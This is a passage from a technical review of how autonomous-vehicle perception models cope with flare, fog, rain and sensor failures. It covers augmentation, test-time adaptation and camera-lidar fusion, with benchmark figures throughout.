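Suppose that under strong flare, 4% of the boxes around real cars and 1% of the false boxes have a confidence of 0.3, a ratio of 4. If the figures without flare are 2% and 4%, the ratio is 0.5. The box under flare therefore moves up the ranking, because flare explains its low confidence.

To learn m, the researchers first trained a network that compares the flared box with the same box in the clean image. Clean copies aren't available on the road, so they trained a second network to produce the same number from the flared box alone. The second network raised the AP for cars from 0.643 to 0.653, and the first reached 0.659. (The starting value differs from 0.641 because it is an average over five test splits.) The AP for traffic lights rose from 0.519 to 0.540. At the threshold where 70% of the boxes were correct, the detector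 found 1.2 percentage points more of the cars.

The method took 19 milliseconds, a tenth of the time for flare removal. About 90% of that went into cutting out the boxes. The total covers running the networks for cars only, so other classes would add time unless their networks run in parallel.

A test on 10,000 ordinary BDD100K images makes the gain harder to interpret. Only a small share of them contain natural flare, yet the AP for cars rose from 0.679 to 0.705 with RT-DETR, but only from 0.657 to 0.658 with YOLOv11. The 2.6-point gain on mostly flare-free images suggests that m also reflects something else, perhaps whether the contents of the box look like a car. A control test on images without flare would have settled this.

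The correction also can't help if the detector produces no candidate box. Ma and colleagues recommend lidar or radar for objects that flare hides completely, and suggest passing m to a fusion system to indicate where the camera is unreliable.

### Dehazing or training on fog

A company that can retrain its detector can instead train it on degraded images. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) compared this with dehazing for detecting small drones against the sky. They added five densities of fog to photographs of drones, using estimated distances and the fog formula above. They trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on clear images, foggy images and mixtures of the two. For dehazing, they compared four methods and chose the DehazeFormer network, which had the best PSNR at every density.

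Fog mainly caused missed drones rather than false detections. Dehazing recovered part of the lost performance for detectors trained only on clear images, especially in moderate and thick fog. It made little difference for detectors trained with fog, which in some cases did better on the foggy images than on the cleaned ones.

Pouladi and colleagues also ran the detectors on videos with a tracker, and scored the result with multiple object tracking accuracy:

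MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / true objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another. MOTA is 1 for perfect tracking and negative when errors outnumber objects. The table shows their results with the ByteTrack tracker, averaged over four videos and the three detector sizes. Thick fog is the densest of the five fog levels.

| Training images | Clear video | Thick fog | Thick fog, dehazed |
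|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Dehazing more than tripled the score of the detectors trained on clear images, but training on fog did much better and needs no extra processing in flight. Adding dehazing to a fog-trained detector gained nothing on average, though the effect varied widely between videos. With dehazing, the largest detector, trained entirely on fog, scored 0.71 instead of 0.18 on one video, while the middle-sized one scored 0.65 instead of 0.96 on another.

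In the lightest fog, DehazeFormer reached 39.3 dB, but the detectors trained on clear images did as well without it as they did on clear video. In the thickest fog, DehazeFormer reached only 23.9 dB.

The same program generated the fog for training and testing, which favours both remedies, and Pouladi and colleagues say their results don't establish how either would do in real fog. Fan and colleagues' small test in real fog gave the same ranking, though. Training the detector on simulated fog raised its mAP by 0.9 points, while all eight separate dehazing methods lowered it. Pouladi and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which training on bad weather generally beat restoration.

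These results make sense if restoration helps mostly by making images look more like the detector's training data. It can't add information about the scene that the sensor didn't record. A detector trained on clear images can therefore benefit, but one trained on fog already handles the original image and can only lose whatever detail the filter destroys.

### Why saturated pixels are lost

A filter can subtract glare only while the pixels still differ. In the earlier example, strong glare turned both the road, at 120, and the dark car, at 100, into 255. A network that processes one image at a time therefore receives the same patch with or without the car, and if the surroundings are also the same, it must give the same output. At best it can fill the patch with what its training images usually show in such a place, which here would be road surface.

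Very thick fog comes close to the same limit. If the fog's brightness is 200 and 5% of the light gets through, the road and the car, originally 20 levels apart, are recorded as 196 and 195. Reversing the formula multiplies that difference by 20 and restores the original 20 levels, but it also turns a one-level error from noise or rounding into an error of 20 levels.

Wu and colleagues excluded saturated areas when training their flare remover because these areas contain little information about the scene. Dai and colleagues say such methods can't fill in the missing content well, and suggest locating the saturated streaks first and then filling them in with a separate program. That may be fine for a holiday photograph, but in a car it would replace a white patch, which a simple program can recognize as missing data, with a plausible picture of an empty road.

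## Training on degraded images and adapting during use

Restoration changes the picture and leaves the detector alone. Augmentation changes the detector instead: developers add altered copies of clean images to the training data, so the network learns to use whatever information a degraded picture still contains. As in the corruption tests, the original labels still fit. The method adds no processing time on the road, but it can't recover saturated pixels any more than restoration can. (Hiding one sensor's data at random during training, called modality dropout, applies the same idea to sensor loss.)

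### From brightness changes to mixed chains

The simplest augmentations brighten, darken or blur an image, or add random noise to it. They take almost no computation, but a network trained on one kind of noise or blur often does no better on another kind.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this by making the training images more varied. For each image, their program builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. It averages the three results with random weights, then averages that mixture with the original image. The averaging keeps the picture recognizable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin it.

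The program makes two such copies of each image, and training minimizes

loss = classification loss on the original + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two copies. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far these probabilities lie from their average and is zero when all three agree. The constant λ sets the weight given to agreement.

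The researchers left out of training any image operations that overlapped with the 15 test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness. The average error of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached an error of about 6.5% on the same benchmark by also training on computer-generated images repainted in other styles.

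### Overfitting to a list of corruptions

Leaving the test corruptions out of training does not guarantee a fair test. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks without motion blur and tested them on motion-blurred images. Training with shifted and rotated copies helped a lot, while colour changes had no effect. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred, so the training images can resemble the test images.

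To measure such resemblance, the researchers recorded how each alteration changes a network's internal features on average. They then took the distance from a test corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here f(a) is the change that augmentation a causes, and f(c) is the change that the corruption causes. The distance uses the nearest augmentation because a network can learn from a small fraction of similar images. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, a smaller distance went with a lower error for most corruptions, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15.

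They then built ten new corruptions that were far from the ImageNet-C ones on this measure but equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

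Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian keeps only about 1 point of its 9-point gain, while AugMix keeps about 5. More varied augmentation generalized better, but every augmentation method tested did worse on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C.

Mintun and colleagues also warned that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve as an independent check. Researchers still use them that way. For example, *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from networks trained on the 15 corruptions and tests the result on the other four.

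*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in models pretrained on web images. Blur and compression are common on the web, so these models have probably trained on most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The paper introduced six less common distortions, such as mosaics built from other pictures, and a large pretrained network averaged 57% accuracy on them. Training on those same six raised its average to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed (99.8% before, 99.2% after).

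Street images from real bad weather show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) trained two segmentation networks on Cityscapes with added blur, fog and noise, then tested them on ACDC. HRNet, the older network, improved from 44.2 to 50.8 in rain and from 58.7 to 60.8 in fog, but fell from 44.2 to 38.3 in snow. SegFormer gained about 4 points each in rain and fog and less than 1 in snow, and did not improve at night. Adding blur and fog mimics the effects of rain and fog on an image, but does not reproduce the look of a snow-covered sidewalk.

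### Rendering rain from scene depth

Altering training images should therefore help more when the alteration is closer to the real condition. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues simulated the physics of rain in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020). Their program needs a clean image, an estimate of each pixel's distance, the camera's settings, the car's speed and a rain rate R in mm/h.

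It starts with drops too distant to appear as streaks. The share of light that survives a distance of d kilometres is

exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

In rain falling at 100 mm/h, about half the light from an object 100 m away reaches the camera, compared with 93% from an object 10 m away. The program also adds the daylight that the drops scatter into the camera.

For each nearby drop wider than 1 mm, a simulator calculates where the drop is at the start and end of the exposure. It picks a matching streak from a database of 20 computer-rendered streaks, each in ten shapes because drops wobble as they fall, and stretches it between those two points. It estimates the light around the drop from the image to set the streak's brightness, then blurs streaks that would be out of focus. Finally, it restores the image's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

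The output is a rainy image with a known rain rate and the original labels. At 100 mm/h, each image takes about two minutes to generate on a single processor core.

The method omits wet roads, dark clouds and drops on the glass. Tremblay and colleagues therefore also trained CycleGAN on clear and rainy images from nuScenes. This network learns to translate images of one kind into another without matched pairs. It produced convincing wet roads but blurred the whole picture and sometimes drew reflections of poles that weren't there. It also gave no control over the amount of rain. A third version translated the image first and then added the physically simulated rain streaks.

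The researchers took a YOLOv2 detector trained on clear nuScenes images and continued its training on 1,000 altered images, with the rain rising from 25 to 100 mm/h. (Training from scratch on heavy rain failed.) The table gives its mAP on 1,000 clear images and 609 images from real rain:

| Method | Clear | Real rain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Trained with physical streaks | 33.5 | 19.7 |
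| Trained with translated images | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Trained with both | 30.6 | 19.7 |
| No retraining, rain removed by software | 32.6 | 18.3 |

The best versions gained 3.4 points in real rain, about a fifth of the gap between clear and rainy images. Combining the methods did no better than using streaks alone and lowered the score in clear weather by 2 points. In simulated rain at 100 mm/h, training with both methods raised the score from 7.5 to 21.7, about four times the best gain in real rain.

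The difference is partly due to the real images, which are gloomy and have blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. Training on physical streaks therefore prepared the detector for something the test barely contained. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that the detector learned to rely on features that survive streaks. It may instead have simply benefited from 1,000 extra images. The table can't rule this out because it includes no detector trained on the same images without rain. The test images also came from only 15 scenes.

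How realistic the images looked was a poor guide to how much they helped the detector. On a scale from 0 to 1, 67 people rated the realism of the translated images at 0.68, the physical streaks at 0.44 and real photographs at 0.77, but the translated images helped the detector least.

Developers can render other conditions in similar ways. Fog requires only the depth-based formula from the previous section, and *OmniLiDAR* (2026) describes optical simulations that add fog and snowfall to lidar scans. For flare, a program pastes a picture of flare onto a clean image, as in the training of flare removers. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) describes such flare as realistic enough to justify the moderate computation, but the effect of simulated flare on detection is poorly measured. The clearest result comes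 from the PaniCar researchers, who got higher confidence by retraining with artificial emergency lights.

### Weather from generative models

Image generators can add effects that physical rendering leaves out, such as wet roads and changed light. But they can also change the objects in an image, which makes the labels wrong.

Bosch researchers tried to limit this risk in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*. They used a driving simulator to record one drive in clear weather and replay it with identical traffic in fog, rain and darkness. An image generator then made the results look like photographs. Because the generator tended to distort cars and traffic lights, the researchers blended its images with the simulator's originals, keeping mostly the simulator's pixels for those objects. They trained another network on these pairs to turn clear images into bad-weather ones, then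 applied it to real clear images from ACDC.

They compared several additions to the labelled clear images when training REIN, a segmentation model with a large pretrained backbone (the part of a network that extracts features from the image). Their simple edits were things like darkening the picture or overlaying soft white blobs as fog. These are the mIoU scores on real ACDC images:

| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
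|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Simple edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Simple edits and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real, labelled bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

In bad weather, the generated images gave almost no benefit beyond the simple edits. Surprisingly, their advantage in the last column comes from clear images. Real images did best in all four bad conditions, leading by 4.7 points in snow, but each one takes hours to label.

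Real images also help most in the conditions they show. In a separate test with an object detector, adding labelled night images gave an AP of 24.5 at night, while adding fog, rain or snow images gave 21.5 to 21.8. Fog was the exception, because adding snow images raised AP in fog to 51.4, while adding fog images raised it only to 44.6.

Generated images did better in other comparisons. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites work by Rothmeier and colleagues in which training on driving scenes generated with Midjourney improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays did little or made it worse. *FrozenDrive* (2026) uses text prompts to turn clear scenes into night or rain, and reports better detection, mapping and planning at night than with hand-written filters.

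The performance loss on clean images varies. In the 2026 segmentation benchmark described above, training on generated edits improved both networks by 2 to 10 points in all four ACDC conditions, but both lost more than 4 points on clear Cityscapes images. ISSA, a 2023 method that swaps visual styles between training images, beat the generated edits in every condition, and with it HRNet lost only 0.2 points on clear images. In *CNS-Bench*, a classifier trained on half generated and half ordinary images improved on real shifted photographs without a significant loss on clean ones.

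Newer generators handle some of the effects that Tremblay and colleagues left out. *RealWeather* (2026) produces more natural drops on the windshield, wiper effects and reflections on wet roads than earlier methods. Heavy fog and spray from vehicles remain difficult, according to *AutoWeather4D* (2026). Neither result shows how much training on the generated images would improve a detector.

Vehicle developers have begun to use generated scenes too. Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis, describes a "world model" built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or time of day in a scene with a text prompt, or turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Waymo presents the model mainly as a way to test its driving software in rare situations, such as a flooded street or a tornado. Bloomberg's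 *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the scenes are also for training. Waymo gives no figures for how much the scenes improve detection in real bad weather.

### Unlabelled images and large pretrained networks

Recording images in bad weather takes much less work than labelling them. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled images from one setting and unlabelled images from another. The usual method is self-training, in which a "teacher" network predicts a class for every pixel of an unlabelled image and a "student" network trains on these predictions as if they were labels. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. If the teacher's predictions have high confidence for 30% of the pixels in a foggy image, that image's predictions get a weight of 0.3 in the student's training loss.

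A student model trained on a teacher model's predictions also learns the teacher's mistakes, such as labeling a snowy sidewalk as grass. The ICM method from Li and colleagues divides each image into 64 patches and replaces patches the teacher is unsure about with ones of the same class that it is sure about. The student must then give the same answer for both versions of the image. This raised the baseline score by 1.3 to 2 points, but patches the teacher has misclassified can still mislead the student.

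Large pretrained backbones are an alternative that needs no bad-weather images. The table shows mIoU scores on ACDC. *Ultra* (2026) is another adaptation method and uses an older backbone. VLTSeg and REIN are segmentation models with backbones of about 300 million parameters.

| Method | ACDC images used in training | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet (2021) | Labelled | 75.0 |
| Ultra | Unlabelled | 73.0 |
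| ICM | Unlabelled | 75.7 |
| REIN | None | 77.6 |
| VLTSeg | None | 77.9 |

The two models that trained on no ACDC images scored highest, though the networks differ in size and design. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) examines whether adaptation still adds much to ordinary training of a large pretrained network. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024) combined adaptation with such a network. The combination scored 1.2 points higher than the best earlier adaptation method of the same size on the kind of images it had adapted to, and 6.1 points higher on other new images. A developer with a fixed budget should probably start with the better backbone, if the car's computer can run it. REIN's results show that labelled bad-weather images still help afterwards.

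### Adapting without labels during use

All of these methods finish before the car leaves the factory. Test-time adaptation continues during use, when the model has only the images it is processing. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the best-known version, usually written TENT. It adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, which means lowering their entropy:

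H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

The sum runs over the classes, and p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. On corrupted images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so entropy can be used in place of the missing labels.

TENT changes only the network's normalization layers. For each channel of features, such a layer calculates

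x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

TENT recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each new batch of images. It then adjusts the scale γ and shift β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the average entropy of its predictions on that batch. The new γ and β apply from the next batch on.

Suppose a simplified network uses one normalized feature, x, to decide whether an image patch shows a pedestrian. Its score is z = γx + β, and the probability of a pedestrian is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At first γ is 1 and β is 0. In a foggy patch x is 0.405, so p is 0.60 and the entropy is 0.673, close to its maximum of 0.693.

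The slope of the entropy with respect to the score is −z·p(1 − p), or −0.097. With a step size of 1, far larger than those used in practice, β rises to 0.097 and γ to 1.039. The patch's probability is now 0.63 and its entropy 0.661. The update made the model more confident without using any information about whether the patch contains a pedestrian. If the probability had started at 0.40, the same rule would have lowered it to 0.37.

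On ImageNet-C, TENT reached an error of 44.0%, compared with 51.7% for AugMix. Most of its benefit may come from its simpler step, recalculating μ and σ. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, that step alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and adjusting γ and β as well brought it down to 14.3%. TENT can also make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

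### Small batches, similar frames and long runs

With a single image, TENT can lower the entropy just by making the model certain of its existing prediction. Wang and colleagues prevent this by using batches, because all the images in a batch share the same γ and β. If the batch in the example also contains an empty patch with a pedestrian probability of 0.20, the same step moves the doubtful patch only from 0.600 to 0.602.

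The ImageNet batches had 64 images in random order. A camera that records 12 frames a second needs more than five seconds to collect 64, and they all show the same stretch of road. If a white truck fills the view, the mean and standard deviation (μ and σ) reflect the truck as much as the weather.

Similar frames also bias the updates. Suppose 95 of 100 patches in every batch are empty and the model gives them a pedestrian probability of 0.20, while the other five show a pedestrian and get 0.60. Lowering β makes the model more confident that the 95 are empty, so the updates keep lowering it. If μ and σ stay fixed, the probability for the five pedestrian patches falls below 0.5 after eight steps of the size used above. From then on, reducing the entropy of those five patches also lowers their pedestrian probability. Smaller steps only slow the drift.

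Later methods address parts of the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA as updating the model only on images with low entropy. SAR looks for parameter values around which the entropy changes little, so that a bad update should do less harm. Filtering by entropy would not fix the example, though, because a limit of 0.6 would exclude the doubtful pedestrians (0.673) and keep the empty patches (0.500). It also does not correct mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

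RoTTA keeps a memory of recent images and was designed for streams in which consecutive images are similar. *ADVMEM* (2025) tested it on short video tracks of objects. When objects of the same class arrived in bursts, as they do on a road, its performance fell by 28% compared with a random order, probably because the memory starts empty and fills with whichever class comes first.

Over longer runs, the model trains on its own errors and they build up. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a method that tracks how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, the method resets part of the network, choosing the layers by the size of the rise. Resetting too late leaves a bad model in use, but resetting too early discards useful adaptation. Concentrated predictions are also an ambiguous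 signal on the road, because a model that is working correctly produces them on an empty motorway.

Most of this work concerns classification. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes test-time adaptation as barely explored for detectors, which have to locate objects as well as classify them. Its list of open problems includes models collapsing when they adapt to only one or a few images. A car's computer would also have to finish the extra calculation between frames.

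### Why a changing model is harder to approve

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the evidence comes from testing a particular version of the software. A model that adapts on the road differs from the tested version after its first update. Each update could also shift the detector's capability boundary, as retraining can, and measuring the shift requires labelled images from the road.

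The order of the images also affects the adapted model. Two identical cars that drive different routes end up with different models, and a car that passes a test in the morning may fail it in the evening. After a crash, investigators would need the model's parameters from the time of the crash, or a log complete enough to reconstruct them.

A developer could limit the problem by adapting only μ and σ within tested ranges, or by having the car switch between a few fixed sets of parameters, each tested separately. Both options reduce the system's ability to handle unforeseen conditions, but engineers can test the model before it is used on the road.

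## Losing a sensor, and models built to work without one

Rain, glare and darkness degrade a sensor's data. A sensor can also stop sending data, send it late or lose part of its view. A car with cameras, lidar and radar could then carry on with the sensors that still work, if its fusion model can use them. Many models with high benchmark scores detect nothing without lidar, even when every camera is working.

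### Kinds of failure

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes failures encountered on real vehicles and provides software that imitates them on clean data. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests 33 models, some of them with missing cameras and frames, in a suite called RoboBEV. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines camera failures with lidar failures. All three use altered data from nuScenes, which was recorded from cars with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar.

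| Failure | Typical cause | What the test software does |
|---|---|---|
| Dead camera | Damage, or something covering the camera | Removes 2, 4 or 5 of the six cameras |
| Lost frames | Intermittent connection | Removes each camera frame with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 5/6 |
| Frozen frames | Connection failure, overloaded cable | Repeats the previous frame |
| Missing lidar beams | A lidar with fewer lasers than the one used in training | Removes 8, 16 or 20 beams |
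| Reduced field of view | A lidar that faces only forwards | Keeps the points in the 120° or 180° ahead |
| Objects without echoes | Dark paint, a film of water | Removes all points from about half of the objects |
| Blocked lens | Mud or dirt | Pastes photographed mud spots onto the image |
| Misaligned sensors | Vibration, wear over many miles | Rotates a camera's assumed direction by 1° to 5° |

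As in other corruption tests, the labels stay the same, so an object that only the dead camera could see counts as a miss.

Misaligned or frozen data can put objects in the wrong place even though each image or scan looks normal. If the software's record of a camera's direction is wrong by 1°, an object 50 m away appears 0.9 m to one side, which is more than the width of a pedestrian. In a car travelling at 50 km/h, a lidar scan that is half a second old places a parked car 7 m from its true position. Yu and colleagues report that in rare cases one sensor's data can stay frozen for over a minute.

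### Two fusion designs

A neural network turns each image into features, which are numbers describing what each small patch shows. Point-level fusion attaches these features to lidar points. For each point, the software calculates where it would appear in the image. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

u = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a point 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels right of the centre. The software copies the features from that pixel, attaches them to the point, and passes all the enriched points to a lidar detector.

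The model starts every image lookup from a lidar point, so without lidar it never uses the images and draws no boxes. Even with a working lidar, it ignores most of each image. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 5% of camera features match a point from a 32-beam lidar. TransFusion, a related model, proposes boxes from lidar and then refines them with camera features. *CrossRay3D* (2025) attributes TransFusion's failure without lidar to this two-stage design.

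In top-down fusion, the model builds a separate map of the ground around the car from each sensor's data, then merges the maps. Lidar points already have known positions, so the software only has to flatten the heights. For cameras, a network first estimates the probability that each image feature lies at each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 m. The software copies the feature to all of these distances, weighted by probability, and adds up the copies that fall in the same 40 cm square of ground. Six cameras produce about 2 million copies per frame. Another network then merges the two maps, and a detector draws boxes from the result. Liu and colleagues made the slowest step about 40 times faster, which made the design practical.

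Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) published a similar design, also called *BEVFusion*, in the same month. They wanted each sensor's part of the model to keep working if the other sensor failed. The design allows this because the camera map needs no lidar data, but whether a particular model can do it depends on its training.

### What happens without lidar

Yu and colleagues tested existing models on the failures without retraining them. The table gives mAP on nuScenes-R, their altered version of nuScenes. CenterPoint uses only lidar, DETR3D uses only cameras, and the other three use both.

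| Model | Clean | Lidar sees only 120° | Half of lidar scans frozen | Half of camera frames frozen | Dirty lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 56.8 | 15.6 | 26.1 | does not apply | does not apply |
| DETR3D | 34.9 | does not apply | does not apply | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 17.6 | 35.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 20.3 | 33.4 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 67.9 | 21.1 | 34.4 | 66.2 | 65.3 |

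All three fusion models tested, including TransFusion, scored zero without lidar. Results were similar on Waymo-R, which is made from Waymo's dataset. TransFusion's score fell from 66.7 to 30.2 when the lidar covered only 120°, but camera failures hardly affected it.

The small losses from camera failures mostly reflect how little these models use their cameras, rather than robustness. Liang and colleagues' complete model scored 67.9 and its lidar part alone scored 64.9, so the cameras added only 3 points. With only the front camera working, the complete model still scored 65.1. MVX-Net, which uses its cameras more, fell to 17.5 in the same test, far below what CenterPoint achieves with lidar alone.

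Top-down fusion also fails if the model has always trained with both sensors. None of the fusion models Xie and colleagues tested worked without lidar, so they kept the lidar data from a 90° wedge in front of the car. With lidar limited to that wedge, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 7.9, while a version trained on cameras alone scored 35.6. TransFusion's mAP fell from 64.5 to 3.4.

A likely reason is that a missing lidar looks to the model like an empty road. Suppose a simplified model calculates a score for one square of ground as

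score = g · (4L − 2) + (1 − g) · (4C − 2)

L is 1 if the lidar data shows an object there and 0 if it doesn't, and C is the same for the camera. The weight g is 0.8 because lidar was the better predictor in training. If both sensors show a car, the score is 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. If the lidar fails, L is 0 everywhere, so the score falls to −1.2 and the confidence to 0.23. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 would discard the box, even though the camera shows the car clearly.

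Liang and colleagues retrained their models on scans with a reduced field of view. With the lidar limited to 120°, the retrained BEVFusion scored 41.5, about twice its score in the nuScenes-R test, while TransFusion scored 21.0, hardly more than before. BEVFusion's top-down design gave it a usable camera map, but it learned to rely on that map only when trained on some incomplete scans.

### Dead cameras, lost frames and combined failures

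Thirty of the 33 models in RoboBEV use only cameras. Its Camera Crash test removes the same cameras throughout, while Frame Lost removes random frames. Each removes about 61% of the images on average over the three severities. Xie and colleagues scored the detectors with the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of this score is mAP, and the other half measures errors in each box's position, size, direction, speed and state. The 22 camera detectors they list all did worse in Frame Lost, where they kept 48 to 65% of their clean NDS, than in Camera Crash, where they kept 53 to 71%.

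Some detectors combine several past frames, and random losses leave gaps in every camera's history. These gaps can't be the whole explanation, because detectors that use a single frame also did worse. A longer history doesn't reliably help either. In Frame Lost, the short-history version of the SOLOFusion detector kept 56% of its score, the long-history version kept 51%, and the version that combined both kept 64%.

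Bad images can also do more harm than missing ones. Cameras usually improve BEVFusion's results, but with very dark images and a working lidar, it scored an NDS of 67.9, below the 69.3 of its lidar-only version.

Cameras matter more than lidar for mapping lane lines and kerbs, which are easier to recognize by colour than by shape. *BEVFusion* (Liu et al.) reports a map segmentation mIoU of 56.6 for cameras and 48.6 for lidar. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) found that losing all cameras cut the mAP of two fusion models for mapping, MapTR and HIMap, by 40% and 69%. A car that loses its cameras may therefore lose track of its lane even if it can still detect other vehicles by lidar.

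Hao and colleagues tested six detectors and four mapping models on ten kinds of corruption and on six pairs of camera and lidar failures. Losing cameras, camera frames or lidar echoes alone had little effect on the detectors, but losing camera data and lidar echoes together did much more harm. As with combined weather, testing one failure at a time can miss this, here because the other sensor compensates for the missing one.

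IS-Fusion, the detector with the best clean score, kept 62% of its NDS on average. CMT, a detector designed to work with either sensor, kept 67%, and BEVFusion kept 55%. CMT was the only detector to beat BEVFusion in all 16 tests.

*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) simulates partly blocked cameras, radar and lidar. The camera images were degraded with dirt, water, scratches and a thin film of soiling. For radar, the researchers switched off one of the five units, removed points or shifted them at random, and for lidar they removed points at random or from a chosen direction. The degraded data cut BEVFusion's mAP from 56.6 to 48.6. A camera model that marks the area vehicles cover fell from 47.4 to 34.3, and a model that combines cameras and radar to draw maps fell from 70.9 to 60.1. Each model has only one degraded score, so the results don't show which kind of blockage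 did the most damage. The researchers say that synthetic blockages only approximate real ones and that their most extreme settings are stress tests.

### Hiding a sensor during training

Modality dropout trains a model to work with whichever sensors it has. For each training example, the program randomly supplies data from both sensors, the cameras only or the lidar only. It replaces the missing data with zeros or an empty point cloud but keeps the labels, so the model still has to find every object. When the lidar is missing, the model can reduce its training error only by making better use of the images.

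Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Modal Transformer*, used this method to train CMT. The table shows mAP on nuScenes.

| Model and training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, always both sensors | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT, modality dropout | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| BEVFusion, modality dropout | 68 | 63 | 32 |

Dropout raised the camera-only score from zero to 38.3 without lowering the score with both sensors, but it did not quite match models trained on a single sensor. Yan and colleagues' CMT scored 40.6 when trained only on cameras and 62.4 when trained only on lidar. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) notes this gap. Its model, MEFormer, narrows the gap by training one shared part of the network to detect objects from either sensor.

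### Gates that weigh each sensor

A model can also learn to change the weights of its sensors from frame to frame, using adjustable weights called gates. In the simplified model above, suppose a small network detects that the lidar map is empty and lowers g from 0.8 to 0.1. The score for the car then rises from −1.2 to 1.6, and the confidence from 0.23 to 0.83. Dropout provides examples of missing sensors for training the gate.

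*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) describes MoME, a model with three parallel decoders, the parts that produce the boxes. One decoder uses cameras, one uses lidar and one uses both. A small network chooses which decoder to use for each possible object. The paper reports that MoME scores 4.2 points higher than CMT without lidar and 1.9 points higher without cameras.

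In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, added gates to three existing top-down detectors. Their method, Grace-BEV, builds two camera maps. Map A uses lidar to place image features at the right distance, and map B estimates distance from the images alone. A small network looks at the average and maximum values in the lidar map and calculates a weight α between 0 and 1:

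camera map = α · A + (1 − α) · B

A second gate multiplies every value in the lidar map and the combined camera map by its own weight before the model merges them.

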